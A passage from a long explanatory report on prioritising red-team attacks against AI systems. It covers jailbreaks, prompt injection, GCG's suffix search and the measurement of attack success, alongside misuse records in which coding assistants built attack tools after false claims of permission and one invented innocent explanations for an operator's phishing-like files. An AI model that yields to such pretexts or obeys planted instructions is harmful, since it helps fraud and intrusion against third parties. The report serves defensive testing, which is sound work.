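# Which attacks to test first when red-teaming AI systems: weighing cost, likelihood and harm

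## What does a red team have to choose between?

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it, as an adversary or a careless user might, to find failures before they do harm. It began in the military and spread to cybersecurity and then to AI. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that for generative AI it has narrowed from an exercise in critical thinking to mostly a hunt for flaws in individual models. Most people in the field still use the term in this narrower sense. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI red teams as often looking for inputs that bring out unwanted behaviour.

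Many of those inputs are jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Safeguards here means everything that stands between an attacker and harmful output, including the model's training, filters on inputs and outputs, account checks and monitoring. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone plants in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from its user's task. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's own testing, gives the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant then shows the user a malicious link.

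Red teaming differs from running a safety benchmark, which gives every model the same fixed set of prompts and scores the answers. A benchmark makes models easy to compare, but as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, its prompts can only cover harms their writers already had in mind. Red teaming takes far more human effort, but it can find new categories of harm and take account of where a model is used. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records, and a mistake in a patient's summary matters much more.

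In practice, each activity supplies material for the other. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a benchmark in December 2026 that includes a test of whether models' refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security firm, draws the attacks for its benchmarks from open red-teaming competitions. Unlike a fixed list of tests, a red team can follow up a promising answer, so it has to keep deciding where to spend its next hour. It may decide badly, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among the method's drawbacks that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

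### The range of attacks

Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot and has instructed it never to reveal how a certain detective novel ends. The easiest attack, which takes one sentence and no skill, is for a customer to ask for the ending and falsely claim that they may know it because they edited the book.

A handwritten role-play takes a little more invention. The customer asks the chatbot to play the detective, now retired, explaining the case to a younger colleague. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists role-play among attacks that exploit competing objectives. In these attacks, the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse.

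The customer could also get there gradually, asking first about the characters, then about who stood to inherit, then about who had no alibi. Each question looks harmless next to the one before. The best-known attack of this type, Crescendo, was first done by hand, and its developers later had another model write the prompts.

Encodings disguise the request. For example, the customer might put the question in Morse code or translate it into a language with few speakers. According to NIST, a model's general training covers more forms of text than its safety training does, so the model can interpret a disguised request without identifying it as one to refuse. Converting text takes almost no effort, but it doesn't work on a model too small to interpret the code. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider such tests on small models likely to be a waste of resources.

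A tester can have a model write the attack prompts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as three models: an attacker, a target and a judge. In the bookshop example, the attacker drafts a question, the chatbot refuses, the judge marks the ending as not revealed, and the attacker drafts another question. No human needs to edit the prompt between rounds, and the team pays for the model calls.

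The attacks so far are all prompt-based. A person or a model writes them in ordinary language or a simple encoding, without using the target's internals. In a gradient-based attack, a program uses the internals of the target or a stand-in model to compute how small changes to the input alter the output. For the chatbot, the program might add a string of characters to the end of the customer's question and keep swapping characters until a cooperative answer becomes likely. The final string usually reads as gibberish.

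The last type of attack chains several weaknesses in a whole product. If the bookshop's chatbot also reads customer reviews and can send email, an attacker might post a review containing instructions that lead the chatbot to open the publisher's file and email out the final chapter. Microsoft's red team has carried out a similar attack on a real product. Its testers used prompts in a little-spoken language to learn the names of the product's internal functions, planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote all the prompts by hand, and the attack took skill and patience but hardly any computing.

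Attacks differ widely in how much computing they need. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three small open models. A science-fiction template needed one response from the target per request. PAIR, in which one model refines prompts and another judges the results, could use up to nine. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard gradient-based method, ran 250 optimisation steps with 512 candidates at each. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, also finds that optimisation and the use of several models require heavy computing and lead to high API costs.

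This ranking of attacks by effort is only rough. An encoding may take less effort than a long conversation. A prompt's style also doesn't determine how much effort it took to find, since the same role-play might come from an idle customer or from thousands of rounds of automated search. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) makes this distinction explicit in its taxonomy, which separates how a prompt works from how someone found it.

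Finding an attack takes more effort than using it, because anyone can paste a prompt once it exists. This matters most for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain (each study sets its own threshold for "most"), since the technique can be reused many times without repeating the search.

### Access and feedback

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST uses "white-box" more broadly, to mean full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and recognises a range of "gray-box" cases in between. It considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface ordinary users have. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and NIST says the main reasons to study them are to test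 a system against worst-case adversaries and to help evaluate mitigations.

Most commercial products give outsiders only black-box access. Attackers can still try gradient-based attacks on them, because an attack found on one model may transfer to another. They can search for an attack on a model with public weights, then try it on a closed one. The developer's own red team doesn't need to do this because it already has the weights.

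A red team also has to choose between static attacks, which are fixed in advance, and adaptive attacks, which change in response to how the target behaves. The number of turns doesn't determine which kind an attack is. *SelfGrader* (2026), which tests a jailbreak detector, treats some multi-turn attacks as static and classes attacks as adaptive if they use the target model's behaviour to search for a better route. In the bookshop, a customer who reads out ten prepared questions is running a static attack.

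### What a success rate counts

Red teams usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, but studies define this rate differently. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, define it as the proportion of attempts that succeed. Nguyen and colleagues define it as the fraction of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, find the name misleading because published figures generally count the goals attackers met, regardless of how many attacks they needed.

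The difference can be very large. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack that works once in 50 tries has a per-attempt success rate of 2%. Over 50 independent tries, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Two studies of the same attack on the same model could therefore correctly report 2% and 64%, if one measures success per attempt and the other measures success over 50 attempts.

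Nguyen and colleagues show the effect without a jailbreak, just by repeating requests, which may be the cheapest attack there is. They gave 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, old open model, and used a second model to judge whether each answer was specific and convincing. By that measure, no request succeeded on a single try. When they made each request 100 times, half succeeded at least once, although some of Llama's answers were incoherent or off the point.

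Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections in a Gray Swan benchmark got through Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. They were probably lower because some targets are much harder than others. For example, if a model always refused nine of ten requests and granted the tenth 47% of the time, the average success rate would be 4.7% per attempt, but repeated attempts could never succeed on more than 10% of the requests. An adaptive attacker can do better than the formula predicts by learning from each refusal.

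Comparisons between attacks go wrong when their success rates are measured differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. The study counted the best of 392 responses to each request for its own method, but only a single response for GCG. A request that worked one time in a hundred would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two figures cannot support the study's conclusion that its method was more effective.

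A person or program also has to decide what counts as success. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into languages with few speakers had a 96.0% success rate when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% when a model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. In many of the "successes" they inspected, the model had only translated the request back into English. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found only five that had developed their own definition of harm.

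Even a sound attack success rate doesn't account for effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that an attack scores the same on the standard measure whether it succeeds on its first query or only after using up its whole budget.

### Cost to the attacker, cost to the tester, and likelihood

The attacker's cost is the money, time, skill and access needed to make an attack work, and perhaps the loss of an account to a ban. Researchers can sometimes estimate it in dollars. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported on attempts to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The attempts succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

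Testing for an attack can take a red team much more effort than carrying it out takes an attacker. An attacker can stop at the first success, but testers have to cover many harms and phrasings, then establish whether an alarming answer is dangerous. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models can judge simple cases such as hate speech but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where only a specialist can assess the answer. An attacker can type a false claim of permission in seconds, while a chemist may need an hour to evaluate the model's response. Dziemian (2026) describes one large campaign, a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models.

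Testers sometimes have an advantage over outside attackers because a developer can run a gradient-based search directly on its own model. An outsider must steal the weights or hope that an attack developed on a substitute model also works on the target.

Likelihood is how probable it is that real attackers will use an attack. It depends on what they stand to gain and which other attacks would serve the same purpose, so neither cost alone determines it. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of practical security as raising the cost of an attack above its value to the attacker. They wrote in January 2025 that most models could still be jailbroken at low cost, and that this explained why real adversaries seldom used costly methods. On that reasoning, an attack's likelihood can change while its cost stays the same. Once the low-cost attacks stop working, an attacker with enough to gain may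 use a costly one.

The harm an attack does depends partly on uplift, meaning what a successful attack lets an attacker do that they couldn't already do with other tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-teaming exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and their reports for rarely checking what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. A jailbreak that yields only information available in any library may be easy and common but do little harm.

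To reason about these choices, a red team needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill, time and money they have. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which treats AI red teaming as a branch of cybersecurity red teaming, finds that AI red teams often neglect this step, focusing on the AI model and overlooking easier ways to achieve the attacker's goal.

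The main disagreement is over which attacker to assume. Some would start with what attackers are likely to do, as Bullwinkel and colleagues advise when they put simple techniques first. Others would start with the strongest attack available, because a system tested only against likely attackers may still fall to a determined one.

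## What do real attackers do, and does it justify testing simple attacks first?

The usual reason for testing simple attacks first is that real attackers seldom use anything else. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, from two universities and three companies, make this claim in the title of their 2022 position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They wrote it after a research seminar in July 2022, where several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Academics had published many sophisticated attacks on machine learning, but the practitioners didn't see them as much of a problem.

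### A hundred phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident in which attackers had used gradients. They then asked a security company for data from a working product, a machine-learning detector for phishing websites. Phishing sites imitate a well-known brand's page to steal passwords or card numbers.

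*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one commercial detector of this type works. It compares a page's appearance with the genuine pages of many brands and produces a confidence score. The detector flags high-scoring pages as phishing because they are probably imitating a brand, and treats low-scoring pages as harmless because they don't look much like any brand. Pages with middling scores go into a queue for staff to inspect.

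Apruzzese and colleagues studied pages that were hard for their detector to classify. There were about 9,000 of these in July 2022 alone, most of them unlike anything in the detector's training data. From the rest, the team took 100 phishing pages, and two of the researchers tried to work out what had made each one hard to classify.

The attackers used crude tricks. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) reprint the counts in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* The most common trick was changing the style of the company's name, on 25 pages, followed by a blurry logo on 23 and cropping on 20. Attackers also left out the name or logo, stretched the logo, or added a patterned background. The counts add up to 147 across 100 pages, so some pages must have combined more than one trick. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of all 100 pages, so anyone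 can check the classification.

The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its title. Near the end of their conference talk, the authors ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their poster says that some attackers may do so. A finished page doesn't show how its maker produced it. A blurry logo may be a deliberate trick or just a bad copy, and only the attacker knows which. The poster also attributes most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted, so many of the pages that got through may not have been attacks on the detector.

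The sample may also leave out successful gradient attacks. If this detector sorted pages as Draganovic and colleagues describe, it would have classed a page as harmless when an attacker had used gradients to push its score very low, and the page would never have reached the queue the researchers studied. The 100 pages are good evidence that crude tricks can confuse a commercial detector, but weak evidence about how often attackers use better ones.

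Apruzzese and colleagues also make an economic argument, which doesn't depend on the sample. Attackers choose the cheapest way to reach their goal, so defenders should prioritise the attacks they are most likely to face. The researchers support this with a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The teams that came first and third needed 320 and 608 queries, and both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing rather than an optimisation algorithm.

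A phishing page that fools the detector must also fool a person. Yuan and colleagues tested this on 470 people, half of whom saw ordinary phishing pages and half of whom saw pages altered to evade detection. People spotted real phishing pages from the set of 100 more easily than ordinary phishing pages. An attacker may therefore avoid a trick that works very well on the detector if it makes too many victims suspicious.

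Later authors have applied the study beyond phishing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects intruders in network traffic, cites it for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade intrusion detection. In their report on Microsoft's red team, Bullwinkel and colleagues adapt the study's title to generative AI, saying that real attackers "prompt engineer" instead of computing gradients. That may well be true, but none of the study's 100 pages involved a prompt, so the claim needs evidence from people attacking language models.

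### Microsoft's advice

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on this work to recommend prioritizing simple techniques and attacks on whole products, because real adversaries are more likely to attempt these.

Part of their case is that, in their experience, basic methods often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. For example, one model that accepted images and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on top of an image.

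This is useful evidence about what works, although the report gives no success rates for the two kinds of attack on the same products. It is not direct evidence of what attackers do, because Microsoft's own staff carried out the operations. For that, Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on the phishing study and on a remark that handmade jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than the strings produced by methods such as GCG. They don't give a count, and even an exact count would mostly show what people like to share. Role-plays are easier to understand and adapt than strings of gibberish, and someone with a valuable jailbreak has good reason to keep it off a public forum, where the developer might see it and fix the weakness.

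Their economic explanation, that attackers have no reason to use elaborate methods while simple jailbreaks work, is more persuasive. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect training to remove the problem entirely. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing some output, there is a prompt long enough to elicit it. Better safeguards can therefore make jailbreaks harder but cannot rule them out.

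### What attackers typed

More direct evidence came in August 2026 from Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group. AI coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex leave logs of their users' prompts on the machines where they run. Talos had collected many of these logs from people who were using AI for crime, or for security work of doubtful legitimacy. It could often read what an attacker had typed, whereas the phishing researchers had to guess at the attacker's method from the finished page.

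Talos found that most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model went ahead. It found no sophisticated encodings or elaborate tricks. Many attackers said they owned the equipment they were attacking. Others said they were taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practise hacking on targets set up for the purpose, or in a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. The models usually didn't ask for proof. Some attackers wrote a general claim of permission into the assistant's stored memory so they didn't have to repeat it in every session.

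Models sometimes objected and then dropped their objections. One operator was using an assistant to send emails about an "account update" to tens of millions of old addresses to find out which ones still worked. The assistant pointed out that people on one of the lists had never signed up for the service and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator replied that the addresses belonged to the service's former users, the assistant dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for why the files were named after other companies. Talos concluded from the records that the operator's claim was not credible.

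In another case, a novice asked the model for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test a home network's defences, and the model built it. The model began to resist as the conversation made the real purpose clearer, but by then the attacker had a basic working version and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to use in attacks.

Some refusals held. One assistant refused to produce a fake personnel form for stealing passwords, or to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. But in other conversations, the same operator got help with password attacks just by making a short statement such as "it's my own site".

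The attackers in these cases used plain language, but they adapted and kept going after a refusal. This suggests that a tester should do more than type a false claim once and record the answer. In the email case, a tester who stopped at the first objection would have counted it as a success for the safeguards. In the flooding tool case, a tester who made only the later requests would have recorded firm refusals and missed that the model had already supplied the tool.

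Novice attackers ended up with tools that worked poorly and that they couldn't improve, while experts built effective systems for breaking into networks. Their prompts differed less in style, since the experts also wrote in ordinary language. The most capable attackers did organise their work more carefully, however. The makers of a framework called Hephaestus divided each intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents, with 15 written playbooks for the different stages. Each agent was given only a small and apparently harmless part of the operation, described in neutral terms. Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted.

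Hephaestus is hard to classify as either simple or sophisticated. By the usual classification it is a prompt-based attack, because it needed no gradients, access to a model's weights or encoding. But designing it took far more work than typing a lie into a chat window. A red team that took "simple" to mean a single short prompt would not have tested for it.

Talos doesn't say how many attackers the logs covered, how many requests the models refused, or how often each kind of claim succeeded. Its statement that "most actors" succeeded summarizes only the logs it happened to have, and nobody could calculate an attack's likelihood from it. Talos also couldn't always tell whether a claim of permission was false, and at least one of the bug hunters in its collection appeared to be genuine.

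The findings may not apply to every kind of harm either, because all the main cases concern computer crime and online fraud. Security professionals make many of the same requests for legitimate reasons, so a model that refused them all would be of little use to defenders. Someone who asks for help with a chemical weapon has far fewer plausible excuses. False claims of permission are an obvious first test for a coding assistant, but the logs provide little evidence of how well they would work in chemistry or biology.

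### Other records of misuse

Reports from AI developers describe the same kinds of pretext. Google found attackers posing as security researchers and as students in capture-the-flag contests to get past refusals by its Gemini models. One attacker asked how to exploit a compromised system and was refused. The attacker then reworded the request as part of a contest, got a useful answer, and kept using the pretext for several weeks. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, this attacker had links to China, and an Iranian group posed as university students.

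The operators of an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 did much the same. According to Anthropic's account, quoted on the weblog mbgsec (2025), they persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. Anthropic suspected that they were a state-sponsored group, and they broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The campaign is probably the best evidence that attackers use simple pretexts even when they have the skill and resources for something more elaborate.

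Anthropic later compared this campaign with many others. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The espionage group scored 100. It had used 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many. The group differed from them in how it had linked the techniques together so that Claude could carry out most of an attack on its own.

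Across all the accounts, technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the other components of the risk score (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). A red team therefore shouldn't assume that the most dangerous attackers are the ones using the most advanced techniques. The study is less informative about jailbreaks, because it records what people used Claude for, not how they got past its refusals. Its largest category, "defense evasion", appears in 84.4% of the accounts, but the term refers to hiding from the victim's security software.

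Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the most notable and novel cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the cyber operations among them, attackers still broke into systems by familiar means, such as stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, though AI had made these methods much faster and cheaper to use. Cases chosen for novelty should over-represent unusual methods, so the absence of such methods here is more informative than it would be in a random sample.

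Some of the attackers in this report targeted AI systems themselves. One criminal planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would process, and the system disclosed its access keys. The attacker then tried the same method on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with small changes for each. Several groups used stolen keys to run their own operations, so someone else paid the bill and the activity appeared under a legitimate customer's name. A thief with a customer's key can get around account checks without a special prompt, so a red team that tests only prompts will miss this attack.

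Attacks that take a lot of effort do happen where there is enough to gain. In February 2026, Google (2026) said it had seen frequent attempts at model extraction, in which someone queries a model systematically to copy its abilities. These attempts came from private companies around the world. A company that wants to build a rival product has much more to gain from a long, laborious attack than a fraudster who wants a phishing email. Google also said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by state-type hacking groups, though this presumably leaves out the use of false pretexts, which it had already reported.

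Attackers can also buy access to a model that someone else has already jailbroken. Google describes an underground service called Xanthorox, which claimed to have its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. A seller can spread the cost of finding a jailbreak over many customers, so an attack that is too expensive or difficult for any one of them could still become common. Google's account doesn't show that anyone has sold a gradient-based attack this way, but it weakens the argument that unskilled criminals will never use one.

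### Who is missing from the records

All of these records include only attackers whom someone noticed. Talos acknowledges that it benefited from attackers' mistakes, because it could read the logs they left behind. Anthropic chose its 832 accounts from those it had banned, selecting ones where investigators had enough detail about what each person had done. An attacker who deleted the logs, spread the work over many accounts or ran an open model on a private machine would be much less likely to appear.

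The effect could be large. Suppose 900 people attack AI systems with simple methods and 100 with elaborate ones. If investigators catch one in ten of the simple attackers and one in a hundred of the elaborate ones, they will record 90 simple attacks and one elaborate attack. Elaborate attackers would be 10% of all attackers but only about 1% of those recorded. To correct for this, researchers would need to know how often each kind of attacker escapes notice, and none of these reports contains such figures.

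Better detection can also make it seem that attackers have changed their behaviour. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They think attackers did become more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

The most familiar gradient-based attacks may really be rare, at least against models that developers host themselves. They usually produce strings that look like gibberish, which should stand out to anyone reading a suspicious account's logs. If attackers used them often, one of these reports would probably have mentioned it. This reasoning doesn't apply to attacks on open models run in private. It is also weaker for searches that produce fluent text, because the attacker can run the whole search elsewhere and send the target only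 the finished prompt.

The espionage campaign partly addresses the worry about skilled attackers, because it was well resourced and still used a simple pretext. But it too is in the record because Anthropic caught it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some skilled attackers use simple methods, but can't show that nearly all of them do.

### When simple attacks stop working

If attackers choose methods that take little effort, stronger safeguards should change which methods they use. The records contain a few examples of this. The easiest response to a refusal is to tell the model a different story, which was enough for Google's capture-the-flag player. Another is to switch models. Talos describes a Spanish-speaking operator who spent a long time trying to persuade one model to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram, then gave up and switched to a model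 without safeguards, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the resulting system copied an app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users.

The safeguards on the first model worked from the developer's point of view, but they made little difference to the victims. This complicates the economic argument, because an attacker can switch to another model if attacking the first takes too many resources. Safeguards are most likely to push attackers towards resource-intensive jailbreaks when the model can do something that less protected models can't.

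Defences against other kinds of attack have already led attackers to use more sophisticated methods. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that staff at five companies had reported over ten months, all of which had got past every layer of email security. They found that sophisticated evasion is increasing, including cloaking, which hides a malicious page from automated scanners. Because every message had beaten the filters, the sample is skewed towards careful attackers, but it includes only emails that a recipient recognised as phishing.

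A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report automated the process, using AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, the agents altered the malware, rebuilt it and tested it again until nothing detected it. The targets were security products, not a language model's safeguards, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention gradients. Still, this is an automated, adaptive search by a real attacker, much like methods in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. The lack of evidence for gradient-based attacks is therefore a poor reason to leave automated attacks out of testing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a wider shift among attackers from early experiments with AI to industrial-scale use. This kind of automation will probably become more common as attacks get cheaper.

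Simple attacks may no longer be worthwhile against the best-protected language models. Microsoft's explanation assumed that most models were easy to jailbreak. By July 2026 that was no longer true of every leading model, since FAR.AI had failed to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Similarly, Anthropic found that all the cyber operations in its September report used its less capable models rather than Fable or the related Mythos models. The company credits its safeguards, but some attackers may also have kept using models that already worked for them. The records of simple attacks come mostly from models with weaker protection, so they may be a poor guide to how people will attack the best-protected ones.

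### Why simple attacks still come first

There is a case for testing simple attacks first even without knowing what real attackers do, because these attacks take little time to try and a success is informative whoever the attacker is. If a coding assistant will help break into a server because the user claims to own it, novices and spies can both exploit that weakness. The developer will have to fix it anyway, and spending a week on a gradient-based search before then would add little. The threat reports strengthen this argument by showing that people do use such claims, and that some of those people do serious harm.

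They also show which simple attacks to try. For a coding assistant, a tester might start with false claims of ownership or permission, repeat them with new details after a refusal, and then split a harmful task into parts that look innocent. It would also make sense to test claims stored in the assistant's memory. A fixed list of famous jailbreaks would cover few of these attacks.

Testing only simple attacks is much harder to justify than testing them first. If the assistant passes all these tests, attackers who would have used a false claim have to give up, go to another model or try something more difficult, so records of what they did before become a less reliable guide to what they will do next. How much this matters depends on what the system can do. If it offers nothing beyond what a freely available model can provide, most attackers will probably go elsewhere. If it can find unknown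 flaws in widely used software, a few well-funded groups may be willing to pay for a harder attack, and those groups are the least likely to have left their logs for Talos to find.

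## How do gradient-based attacks compare with prompts in cost and effect?

A well-funded attacker who fails with a false claim or a role-play might turn to a gradient-based method such as GCG. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced GCG, and many later attacks are variations on it.

### How GCG works

GCG searches for a suffix, a string at the end of the request, that makes the model begin its answer cooperatively. In the bookshop example, where the request is for the novel's ending, the attacker might choose the opening "Sure, here is how the novel ends". The attacker doesn't specify the rest of the answer, because Zou and colleagues found that a model that has started to comply usually continues. They made the opening repeat the request because a suffix could otherwise produce a "sure" by changing the subject.

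Language models read and write text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Call the request x, the suffix s, and the tokens of the chosen opening y₁ to y_H, where H is the number of tokens. The attacker looks for the suffix with the lowest loss:

L(s) = −[log p(y₁ | x, s) + log p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, s, y₁, …, y_{H−1})]

Here p(y₁ | x, s) is the probability that the model starts its answer with y₁, given the request and the suffix. The next term contains the probability that it continues with y₂, and so on to the end of the opening. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the loss is low when the model is likely to write the whole opening. For example, if the opening has eight tokens and each has a 50% chance of following the ones before it, the model will write all eight 0.4% of the time. If a better suffix raises each chance to 90%, that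 rises to 43%.

Finding a better suffix is hard because text is discrete. Someone attacking an image classifier can brighten a pixel very slightly and follow the gradient in many small steps. With text, the attacker has to replace a whole token, and the real effect may differ a lot from the one the gradient predicts. Testing every replacement would take too long, since a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens give about 600,000 ways to change a single token, and each needs its own run of the model.

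GCG therefore uses the gradient to make a shortlist. At each step, it computes the gradient once to estimate roughly how every possible swap would change the loss. It keeps the 256 most promising replacements for each of the 20 positions, picks 512 of these 5,120 swaps at random, and runs the model on each to measure the true loss. It makes the swap with the lowest loss and starts again. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, so one search could test 256,000 suffixes.

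Nearly all the computing goes into these tests. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the compute used by a smaller version of GCG that tests 128 candidates per step. It counts the gradient as equivalent to three of those tests, or about 2% of the search's compute. For anyone who has the weights, calculating the gradient takes little computing and makes the guesses better.

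Gradients improve an attack's guesses but don't guarantee success. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, produce 100 harmful strings word for word. GCG succeeded on 88, while two earlier gradient-based methods succeeded on none. A third, AutoPrompt, tested as many candidates as GCG but chose a single position to change at each step, and it succeeded on only 25. The loss is also only a stand-in for what the attacker wants, and *Beyond Attack Success Rate* points out that the suffix with the lowest loss doesn't always produce a jailbreak.

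Researchers have since made the search more efficient. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes one variant that tests candidates on a smaller model and another that uses gradients from earlier steps to guide the next. Other variants change several tokens at once. But *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) finds that these methods still rely on gradient access and repeated optimisation, which makes them unrealistic in some settings.

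### Attacks that don't need gradients

Writing a prompt by hand mainly takes the time of a person with good ideas. An attacker who is short of ideas can try many random variations. Some programs take known jailbreaks and keep altering the wording. Others run a random search over tokens, with much the same objective as GCG but without its shortlist of candidate tokens. The program changes some of the suffix at random and keeps the change if the model becomes more likely to begin its reply cooperatively. The attacker doesn't need the weights but does need to see the probabilities the model gives to its next token, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

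PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompts, needs only the target's replies, so it works on almost any product. But every failed attempt goes to the target, so the provider may notice a long series of suspicious requests and ban the account. Searching on an open model with GCG avoids this, though the result may not work on the target.

An attacker who has the model's weights doesn't need to use gradients. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) presents an attack that makes random changes to the numbers representing a prompt inside the model. It reports that this attack works better and takes less computing than a recent method that needs gradients and a compute-intensive preparation stage. A red team with white-box access should therefore consider other attacks as well as GCG.

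### Comparisons on equal terms

Studies usually give each attack a fixed number of steps, which is misleading when a step of one attack takes much more computation than a step of another. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead counted the arithmetic operations performed by every model involved, including the judge. They tested three attacks on small open models: GCG, PAIR, and a program that picked at random from eight handwritten templates and disguises for each attempt.

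Templates succeeded most often and used the least computing. To succeed on half the requests against the final version of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, GCG needed about 20 times as much computing as the templates and seven times as much as PAIR. Within ten steps, the templates had succeeded on 90% of requests, PAIR on 79% and GCG on 54%. A GCG run over 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, while the other attacks took an hour or less.

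The gap was wider on bigger models. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion from the same family, the computing needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold for GCG but less than tripled for templates. GCG runs the target more than a hundred times per step, so the computing it needs rises steeply with the target's size.

But Zou and colleagues used 500 steps instead of ten. At the same speed, that could take 150 to 500 hours. The study is good evidence that GCG is a poor use of a small budget, but it doesn't show what GCG would achieve with a large one.

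In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) allowed much longer searches. They ran five attacks on ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 300 harmful requests. They required every prompt to pass the same gibberish filter, since a defender could easily install one.

The filter measures perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for surprising text. To build it, Boreiko and colleagues counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text, including books, web pages and code. The filter checks every stretch of eight tokens in a prompt and rejects the prompt if the pairs in any stretch are too rare. They set the limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass, and adapted each attack to search only for prompts that would pass the filter.

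| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
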